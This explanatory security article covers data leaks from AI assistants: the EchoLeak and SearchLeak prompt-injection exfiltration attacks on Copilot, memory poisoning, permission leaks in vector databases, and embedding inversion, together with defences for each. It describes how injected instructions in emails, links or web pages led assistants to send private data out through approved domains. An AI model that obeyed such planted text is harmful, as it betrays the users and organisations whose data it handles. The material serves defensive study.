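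The link and image filters shared a weakness, although they looked like two separate layers. The CSP blocked the first attempts to load an image from the attacker's site, so Aim Labs had to search the approved domains for a way around it. The policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, 11 of which allow every subdomain of a site. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would forward the data only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, a condition the Teams service did not have.

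In a post with the same title as Ravia's, Willison calls the Teams service an open redirect, but Ravia says the Teams server fetched the address itself. The difference matters to a defender because a browser applies a CSP to redirects too. It would have blocked a redirect to an unapproved site, but it had no control over a request from Microsoft's server.

Microsoft describes some of its defences as deterministic, meaning they are guaranteed to stop a particular attack however the model behaves. Such a guarantee can be narrow. In EchoLeak, the CSP worked as written and the browser contacted only approved domains, but the attack could still leak data.

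### Which repairs would have worked?

Reddy and Gujral recommend changes at almost every stage:

- mark outside content as untrusted, and tell the model not to obey it
- answer from internal sources by default, and use outside email only when the user asks for it
- limit answers to a safe subset of Markdown, and follow redirects before showing a link
- scan answers for secrets and for unusually long or random text
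- shorten the CSP's list of domains and avoid entries that cover every subdomain
- load permitted images through a proxy, a server that fetches them for the browser and accepts only addresses the application has signed
- ask the user before the assistant contacts an outside site

The caption of their table calls the ratings for these measures theoretical, although their text refers to "our tests". They ran no experiments, so the ratings are informed opinion. At least one looks too generous, because it treats a list of allowed addresses as effective against the Teams route when Copilot's list already included Teams.

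Separating internal and outside sources gives the most protection, because the attacker's email would not have been in the prompt when the employee asked about internal work. It is also the most disruptive fix. A sales manager who wants to compare a customer's email with an internal price list needs both in the same prompt, and that request would still be open to attack. The signed proxy is less disruptive. The model cannot forge a signature, so it cannot invent a working image address, but this protection is lost if the application automatically signs every address the model writes.

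Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data, and argues that a specific name will help developers build specific defences. Willison doubts that it needs a new name, since models have never been able to take the source of their tokens into account. Both can be right, because the model cannot enforce the boundary between trusted and untrusted content, but the application can identify which documents came from outside and keep them out of a prompt.

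### SearchLeak and the order of events

A year later, Copilot leaked data through another image. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack that began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot's search page automatically ran a prompt contained in the link. The prompt told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line, which might include a security code, in an image address.

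Microsoft had a filter that turned the finished answer into inert text so that the browser would not load any images. But Copilot displayed its answer piece by piece as the model wrote it, and the filter ran only at the end, after the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's image search servers then fetched the attacker's address. Bing had also been on the list that Aim Labs published in 2025. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824.

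Varonis advises developers to clean output at the moment of display and to review every approved domain that fetches URLs on behalf of its visitors. The application can still show ordinary text immediately, pausing only when a link or image begins, until it has received and checked the full URL. A scanner for card numbers needs a similar short delay, because the first half of a number looks harmless.

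In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported that Varonis had found CoSnitch, a leak that used malicious links and planted entries in Copilot's memory. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, together named ReLeak.

### What Google and OpenAI do

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, so EchoLeak's image route does not apply to it. For links, Gemini relies on Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious links with a notice. This is less certain than blocking outside images, because an attacker's new site may not have a bad reputation yet.

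OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep loading pages and images from all over the web. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's crawler, a program that collects public web addresses without access to users' conversations. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler is very unlikely to have recorded an address that contains a user's private data, because the model has only just created it. If the crawler has not recorded an address, ChatGPT either tries a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

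This avoids having to decide which sites are trustworthy, but it still leaks a little information. Embrace The Red points out that an attacker could assign a meaning, such as a letter or digit, to each of several existing public pages, so that the order in which the agent visits them spells out a secret. Six visits could reveal a six-digit security code. Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from loading the same address twice in one session, or answering repeat requests from a stored copy. Either would make the attack harder, though an attacker with more pages could get around either measure.

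A control also has to be in every version of a product. Embrace The Red found that OpenAI's earlier link check was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps. Google reduces this risk with a central policy engine. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, the engine controls link cleaning, user confirmation and which tools an assistant may use in sequence. Staff can block a new attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model, but this fix may cover only the reported pattern.

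OpenAI also offers a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026 and limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests (description quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI Help*). Injections can still reach the model and make its answers wrong, but they have fewer ways to send data out.

### Do two checks miss less than one?

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that together they miss 1%. The correct formula is:

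share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if they fail independently, so that the second catches 90% of the attacks that got past the first. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%.

Checks that read the same extracted text often fail together. For example, an application might face 1,000 attacks and use two text classifiers that each miss 100. In 50 of the attacks, the instruction lies outside the page boundary, where the scanner's extraction program drops it but the assistant's does not. Both classifiers miss these 50 because they never receive the instruction. Each also misses 50 of the other 950, and if those failures are independent, about three attacks get past both. The pair therefore misses about 53 attacks, or 5.3%, more than five times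 the 1% estimate from multiplying their individual miss rates.

A third text classifier would not catch any of those 50. A check on the destination of outgoing requests might catch some, because it does not depend on the extracted text. If this check also misses 10% of attacks, independently of the classifiers, the number of missed attacks falls from 53 to about five.

Even this estimate holds only if attackers do not adapt. Copilot's defenses had different inputs, since its classifier checked the email, its filters checked the answer and its CSP worked in the browser. The layers made the attack slower to develop, but Aim Labs worked on one at a time and produced an email that got past all of them.

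A team can measure the combined miss rate directly by running the same attacks through the whole system and counting those that succeed. If none of about 300 attacks succeeds, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

### Broken links, blocked data and approval fatigue

False alarms also add up. If three checks each interfere with 2% of harmless answers, and their mistakes are independent, the three together will interfere with about 6%.

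The damage depends on what the application does with a suspicious item. Removing a link from a research summary can leave the reader unable to check its sources, while showing the address as plain text keeps the information but is slightly less convenient. Some links, such as those for resetting a password or opening a shared file, work only if the address contains a personal code. These private addresses will not be in OpenAI's public index, so the user will get a warning for a legitimate link.

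Scanners for sensitive data can remove information that a user has good reason to request, such as an employee's bank details requested by a payroll clerk. The application could show the details to the clerk but keep them out of web addresses and messages to outsiders. This is more useful than deleting account numbers from every answer, but the scanner then needs information about where each piece of text is going.

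Approval requests are easy to add but quickly lose their value. If an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, an employee will answer about 10,000 requests in a working year, and perhaps one of them will be an attack. OpenAI warns that frequent prompts can train people to click through without thinking, and Lan and colleagues argue that approving every network request would remove much of the benefit of an agent. An application can use rules to approve routine requests, such as loading a page already in a public index, and ask the user only when private data is about to leave or an action would be hard to undo.

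## What vector databases can leak and what they can let in

Output filters and approval requests deal with one exchange at a time, but a vector database may keep a document for years and supply it to hundreds of later prompts. This creates three weaknesses that need separate fixes. A search can return documents the user has no right to read. An outsider can get a document into the collection and wait for someone to ask about its subject. Anyone who copies the stored embeddings can turn some of them back into text.

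### Two customers, one index

A similarity search ignores who owns each passage. Suppose a company sells an assistant to small businesses and keeps all their documents in one index. A bakery and a garage use the same courier. The baker asks, "What discount does our courier give us?", and the application retrieves the five closest passages. The full ranking starts like this:

| Rank | Owner | Passage |
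|---|---|---|
| 1 | Garage | Courier contract with a 15% discount |
| 2 | Bakery | Courier contract with an 8% discount |
| 3 | Garage | Email about courier rates |
| 4 | Garage | Courier invoice for May |
| 5 | Garage | Courier invoice for June |
| 6 | Bakery | Courier invoice for June |
| 7 | Bakery | Email from the courier ending the discount |

Without a permission check, the model receives the garage's contract first. It may tell the baker that the discount is 15%, which is wrong and reveals the garage's terms.

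If the application searches first and then removes the garage's passages, only one of the top five is left, and the assistant answers 8%. The answer reveals nothing about the garage, but it is out of date because the email ending the discount ranked seventh. If the application filters by permission before searching, it ranks only the bakery's passages, and the email comes third.

Filtering after the search works worst for small customers. If the bakery owned 1% of the passages and they were evenly mixed with everyone else's, the application would have to fetch about 500 results to expect five from the bakery. The other 495 would pass through the application's memory, where a bug or careless logging could expose them.

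Filtering first can be harder to do quickly. Many vector databases link each entry to similar ones and follow those links towards the question. If the user is allowed to read only a few entries, following links can miss good matches. For a small customer with a few thousand entries, the database can instead quickly compare the question with every permitted entry.

### How well permission checks work

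*Securing the Agent* (2026) found that retrieval without permission checks leaked other customers' data in 98–100% of probes. Even an incomplete check leaks far less. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, reports that moving the check into the database engine cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, which is weak evidence by itself. A stronger reason to move the check is that the engine applies it to every query, including those from code whose programmer forgot about permissions.

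Those figures come from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which used 50,000 documents to compare a single PostgreSQL database with a common arrangement of a vector database, a separate permissions database and a cache. The single database also cut the delay for queries limited to one customer by 74%. Budigi and Sirigiri changed the whole system, so the result does not isolate the effect of filtering first.

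Using a single database also avoids keeping a second copy of the permissions, which could go out of date. With a second copy, an employee who leaves a project at nine o'clock can still search its files until the copy updates at ten.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two alternatives to filters. A company can keep a separate index for each group, which suits the bakery and the garage but requires many duplicates if groups share documents. Or it can transform the embeddings, for example by rotating each group's vectors differently, so that one group's questions do not match another group's documents. Search still works within a group because rotation preserves the distances between its vectors. But an attacker with enough matching pairs of ordinary and rotated embeddings could work out the rotation and undo it, so rotation is a poor substitute for a permission check.

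The user's permissions can also be too broad. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that drafts replies to email. A manager may be allowed to read a salary file that the recipient of the reply is not allowed to see. The safest rule is to retrieve only what every reader of the result may see. The paper calls for deterministic enforcement, so instructing the model to keep information confidential is not enough.

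Permission checks also don't limit how much text authorised users can extract. *Protection Is Not One Event* gives the example of a paying subscriber who gets the model to reproduce whole chapters of copyrighted books. The operator needs a separate limit on how much text the model reproduces.

### Planted documents

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a planted document works only if the search returns it for the attacker's target question and its text then changes the model's answer. A defence needs to prevent only one of these. Of the research they surveyed, 28% covered such attacks and 15% covered general defence frameworks.

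OWASP's example of a CV with instructions in white text is easy to retrieve, because a recruiter who asks about a candidate will get that candidate's CV. But the application usually splits documents into passages before storing them, so an instruction in the hobbies section may not come up when the recruiter asks about work experience. Splitting can also divide an instruction between two passages, so the application should check the whole document first.

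To prevent the attack, OWASP recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content. Detecting hidden content helps, but white text gets through because extraction tools ignore formatting.

OWASP also advises companies to accept data only from trusted and verified sources. A recruiting company can't do that, because its system exists to receive files from strangers. The company can instead keep applicants' files in a separate collection, label them as untrusted, and give the assistant that reads them no tools for sending messages or changing records.

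A planted document can do harm without containing an instruction. A forged price list can make an assistant quote the wrong price, yet it contains nothing an injection classifier is designed to flag. Only a record of where the document came from, or a comparison with the genuine price list, would reveal the forgery.

### Hidden text that becomes a memory

Some assistants save facts from a task and retrieve them in later conversations. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on a scenario that the security company Forcepoint published in August 2026. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom of the page names "ABC Travel Support" as the official provider for emergency bookings. Forcepoint shows that in the extracted text, this claim follows an ordinary warning about heavy rain, and nothing marks it as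 hidden. The assistant stores the claim as a useful fact.

A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support. A scanner checking this conversation finds an ordinary question and a short, politely worded memory.

Forcepoint's example is hypothetical. TechRadar also describes MINJA, a 2025 attack in which the attacker only sent ordinary queries. It planted a false record in more than 95% of attempts and changed later behaviour in more than 70%, on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. A January 2026 paper noted that the conditions were idealised, and newer models may behave differently. Some companies already use a milder version, adding instructions to "Summarize with AI" links so that assistants will remember the company as a trusted source.

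Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, the source type, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" raise the score, as does a web domain or supplier that has not appeared before. Memories about payments, bank details or security contacts get extra weight. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system holds the new one until the user confirms it.

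The contradiction check would stop ABC Travel Support only if the assistant already had a different travel provider in memory. An attacker can also avoid suspicious phrases and state a false fact. TechRadar points out that scoring makes poisoning harder but does not change how an agent treats a memory that gets through. A stricter rule would save nothing from outside content unless the user approves it. Most useful memories, such as a preferred airline or a child's allergy, come from the user's own messages, so approval requests would probably be rare.

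### Checks from arrival to deletion

The best time to check a document is before it enters the database. The check runs once, in the background, so the 68 seconds PhantomLint took on an average paper would rarely matter. The program that runs this check should also remove invisible characters and run an injection classifier. Some assistants write memories in a separate process after a conversation ends, and that process needs its own check.

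Each stored passage should have a source record containing:

- the original file, with a checksum that reveals any later change
- who supplied it, when, and from what address or account
- the versions of the extraction program and the embedding model
- the results of the checks
- who may read it

The application can use this record when it builds a prompt. For example, it can leave out strangers' documents when the user has asked the assistant to pay an invoice. If a better detector comes out, the company can also rescan the original files for attacks that the old detector missed.

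OWASP recommends detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. Each entry should include the user, the question, the permission filter, and the passages returned with their similarity scores. Some patterns are worth an alert:

| Pattern in the log | Possible attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A new document appears in answers to many unrelated questions | Planted text written to match widely | A general document, such as a staff handbook |
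| One account searches far beyond its usual subjects | Someone collecting documents | An audit or a change of job |
| A program reads thousands of raw embeddings | Copying for inversion | A backup or a change of embedding model |
| A marker document belonging to one customer appears in another's results | Use of a broken permission check | A mistake in a customer's permissions |

To detect the last pattern, the company has to place a decoy document in each customer's collection and regularly search for it from other accounts. Most applications need only the matching text, so the company can restrict raw embeddings to programs that make backups or rebuild the index.

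To fully delete a planted document, the company has to remove the file, its passages, their embeddings, any cached answers, and any memories the assistant wrote after reading it. In Forcepoint's example, deleting a saved copy of the travel page would leave the false provider in memory. The company can use the source record to find such memories. Some databases only mark an entry as deleted until they next rebuild the index, and restoring an old backup may bring the entry back.

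### How embedding inversion works

Many databases store each passage's text beside its embedding, and a thief who gets both doesn't need inversion. The attack matters when the embeddings are stored apart from the text. For example, an outside service may hold only the vectors, or a company may log the embeddings of past questions and assume they are anonymous.

John Morris and colleagues introduced the best-known method, vec2text, in 2023. The attacker trains two models on texts and their embeddings, then repeats a short cycle for each stolen embedding:

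1. Guess. The first model turns the stolen embedding into a draft text.
2. Re-embed. The attacker runs the draft through the embedding model that the victim used.
3. Compare. The attacker subtracts the draft's embedding from the stolen one.
4. Correct. The second model receives both embeddings, the difference and the draft's words, and writes a better draft.

The process repeats from step 2 until the similarity stops improving. Suppose the stolen embedding came from the note "Mr Shah's biopsy is on Tuesday." The first draft might be "The patient has a test on Tuesday", with a similarity of 0.85. The second might be "Mr Shah has a biopsy on Tuesday", at 0.97, and the third could be the note itself, at 1.00.

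The attacker needs no text from the victim. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained their models on 8.8 million public web passages. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, training took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. An attacker has to train only once per embedding model and can then use the trained model on any database built with that embedding model.

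Newer attacks need even less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs only a few leaked embeddings and access to the victim's embedding model. Zero2Text needs no training, because a language model proposes sentences and the attack keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. The attacks in the paper's comparison all need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Keeping the embedding model private therefore offers some protection, though an employee or a breach could still expose such pairs.

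### How much text comes back

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on three embedding models, with 800 texts of each type. The table shows the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
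| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related texts were prompts for a chatbot, not medical records. Many probably used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which are easy to reconstruct. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about one sentence. The study covered one attack, with one training run per model, and had no control in which the attacker received the wrong embedding. This matters for the looser similarity measures but hardly for exact matches, since an attacker is very unlikely to guess a whole sentence by chance.

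The true risk for short texts may be higher than these figures. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept only one draft at a time. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiment on GTR-base with 32-token texts. One correction recovered 1% of the texts exactly, 20 corrections recovered 58%, and 50 recovered 59%. When the attack also kept several competing drafts, exact recovery rose to 94%, close to the 92% that Morris reported. The two studies used different texts and training, but an attacker who makes more corrections would do better than one who stops after five.

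The attack is much weaker on longer texts. Seputis and colleagues recovered only 8% of passages exactly when they tested passages of about 81 tokens with an older OpenAI embedding model. The rest were often close. The average BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the word sequences in two texts match, was 0.54. It fell to 0.15 for news articles of about 127 tokens. RAG systems often store longer passages than that, so an attacker would usually get only fragments. These can still contain a patient's name and diagnosis, and neither study measured how often such details were recovered.

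Seputis and colleagues also tested passwords from a real leak, with 1,000 at each level of difficulty. The attack on the OpenAI embeddings recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "sandy13", and 4% of the hard ones. A company should therefore keep passwords and access keys out of a vector database.

### Hiding the text with noise

*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in RAG, found relatively few defences that work on the embeddings themselves. The simplest is to add a small random number to each value before storing the embedding. Researchers usually draw these numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. For an embedding with 768 values, the noise has a typical length of:

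0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the original vector. If the original has length 1 and the noise has length 0.28, Pythagoras' theorem gives the noisy vector's length as √(1 + 0.28²), or about 1.04. The cosine similarity between the original and the noisy vector is then 1 / 1.04, or about 0.96.

Search still works on noisy embeddings because only noise in the direction of the question's embedding affects the comparison, and that noise is typically about 0.01. Noise disrupts the inversion attack more because the attack uses all 768 values. If the attacker can only get noisy results from the embedding model, the stolen embedding and the draft's embedding both contain noise, and the difference between them contains noise of length about 0.39. For a draft with a true similarity of 0.97, the real difference is only about 0.24, so the attack mostly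 corrects for noise instead of wrong words.

### Removing the noise

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, showed in August 2026 that an attacker can remove part of this noise first. The usual way to train a denoising program is to compare its output with clean embeddings, which the attacker doesn't have. But if the attacker knows the size of the noise, a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the program's expected error from noisy embeddings alone:

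estimated error = |h(y) − y|² + 2σ² × s − dσ²

Here *y* is the noisy embedding, *h(y)* is the program's output, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *d* is the number of values. The sensitivity *s* is the sum of how much each output value changes when the matching input value changes. The formula gives the right error for a program that returns its input unchanged. The first term is then zero and the sensitivity is 768, so the estimated error is 768σ², or about 0.077. This equals the average squared length of the noise, all of which remains in the output.

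The attacker can learn the size of the noise by submitting the same text ten times and measuring how much the results vary, which gives σ to within about 1%. The attack then trains the denoiser and the guessing model together, and denoises both embeddings before each correction. These are the average BLEU scores, with outputs of up to 32 tokens:

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text on clean embeddings | 0.63 | 0.44 |
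| vec2text trained and tested on noisy embeddings | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Denoising attack on noisy embeddings | 0.49 | 0.32 |

On GTR-base, the denoising attack improved the score by about 154% and reached 78% of the score on clean embeddings. It still scored 0.40 when the noise was twice as strong as in its training. The measured similarity between clean and noisy embeddings was 0.966 for GTE-base, which agrees with the calculation above, but 0.918 for GTR-base. GTR-base vectors with a length of about 0.64 instead of 1 would explain the lower figure, since the same noise changes the direction of a shorter vector more.

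The attack scored only 0.08 on news articles. But vec2text scored only 0.10 on clean embeddings of the same articles, so the articles' length protected them far more than the noise did.

A company that uses noise anyway should add it once, before storage. If the database added new noise each time it returned an embedding, an attacker could average 100 copies and reduce the noise to a tenth of its length.

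Rounding the embeddings is another defence. Seputis and colleagues rounded each value to one of 256 levels, which cut vec2text's BLEU score on one dataset from 0.59 to 0.19 without changing search quality. However, they attacked the rounded embeddings with a model trained on unrounded ones. An attacker who retrained the model on rounded embeddings would probably regain much of the lost accuracy, as happened with noise.

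Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025), in *TextCrafter*, trained a program to choose the direction of the noise. It kept BLEU below 0.03, but its noise vectors were about nine times as long as the usual kind. Text classification accuracy fell from 86–98.5% to 74.5–79%. They did not test search, which could suffer at least as much.

### STEER, Shadow Queries and encryption

*Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei et al., 2025) introduces STEER, a method that protects a user's question from the company that runs the database. Normally that company receives the question as text and creates the embedding itself. With STEER, the user runs a small embedding model locally. The user first embeds some harmless texts with both the local model and the company's model, and calculates a mapping from the local embeddings to the company's. The user then embeds each question locally, applies the mapping and sends only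 the resulting vector.

Against vec2text, this cut the BLEU score for recovered questions from 0.52 to 0.04 or less. He and colleagues emphasise that, with their better mappings, the share of relevant documents in the top 100 results fell by under 5 percentage points on four datasets and by 5–7 on the fifth. But many RAG applications put only a few passages in the prompt, and in the top five results the loss was 6 to 16 points.

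The attack used to test STEER was not designed for it, and it can still reveal a question's topic without recovering the wording. In one published example, the attack reconstructed a question about where the body absorbs iron as a garbled passage about iron absorption. The provider can also see which stored documents matched the question, and STEER does not protect those documents.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, protect stored documents by storing embeddings of questions instead of embeddings of the documents. For each document, a language model writes ten questions that the document could answer, and the database stores the embeddings of those questions in random order. A user's question matches one of them, and a separate list links that match to its document.

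The study measured the word overlap between the recovered text and the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.91 with no defence, about 0.40 with noise and 0.27 with Shadow Queries. When an attacker knew about the defence, collected similar embeddings and asked a language model to rebuild the document, the score reached 0.34. Search quality changed little on most of the ten datasets, but on one, the share of questions with a relevant result in the top ten fell by 11 points.

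The generated questions share about 28% of their words with the documents, almost the same as the recovered text. So the attack probably recovers the questions well, and the protection depends on how much each question reveals. One example question in the paper is whether a certain protein reduces tumours in a blood cancer, which is the document's main finding. A question such as "When is Mr Shah's biopsy?" would be just as revealing in a hospital's database. Feng and colleagues tested the attack only on documents cut to 32 tokens.

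Ordinary encryption protects embeddings on stolen disks and backups. But the database has to decrypt them to search them, so an intruder in the running system can still copy them. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a search without decryption, but He et al. report that such schemes take nearly two days to answer one query over 4,096 items. Methods designed for search may be much faster.

| Defence | Protection | Retrieval loss | Cost |
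|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks | Stop unauthorised searches, but not theft of the database files | None if the filter runs first and the search is exact | Low, but the permissions have to be accurate |
| Noise | Weak against an attacker who removes it | Very small | Almost none |
| STEER | Hides the wording of questions, but not stored documents | 6–16 points in the top five results | A small local model and a one-time mapping |
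| Shadow Queries | Hide most of a document's wording, but may reveal key facts | Usually small | Ten embeddings per document, written by a 32-billion-parameter model |
| Ordinary encryption | Protects stolen disks and backups | None | Low |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Hides embeddings even from the database provider | None in principle | Far too slow for most uses |

Most companies should start with permission checks and ordinary encryption, which are cheap and don't make answers worse. Shadow Queries are worth testing when an outside provider holds the embeddings and the company keeps the documents. For a million documents, the 768-value embeddings would then take up about 31 gigabytes instead of 3. That storage is affordable, but generating ten million questions could be expensive. Adding noise to embeddings gives little protection against an attacker who has read the August 2026 paper.

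### What input and output checks can reach

Input monitoring is most useful against planted documents. It can catch them when the application stores a document and again when a passage enters a prompt. Output filtering can then stop an injected answer from sending data to an attacker. Neither check is likely to catch a plain false statement, such as one that names a fake travel provider.

A permission failure is harder to detect. An input scanner would classify the garage's contract as a harmless business document. An output filter might detect a planted marker or another customer's account number, but a 15% discount looks the same whichever customer negotiated it. The reliable fix is to enforce permissions in the database query.

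Input monitoring and output filtering can't stop a thief from reconstructing text from stolen embeddings. The thief copies the embeddings from the database, a backup or a log and does the reconstruction on another computer, so the application's model receives no prompt and produces no answer to check. The attack may send draft reconstructions to a commercial embedding service, but they look like any other customer's requests.

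The protection therefore has to be in place before the theft. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the access controls and retention limits that suit the text they came from. If a medical practice deletes patient letters after ten years, for example, it should delete their embeddings at the same time. Changing the embedding model after a theft does not protect the copies already taken. The company should respond as if the thief has the documents, by replacing any passwords in them and warning the people they describe.
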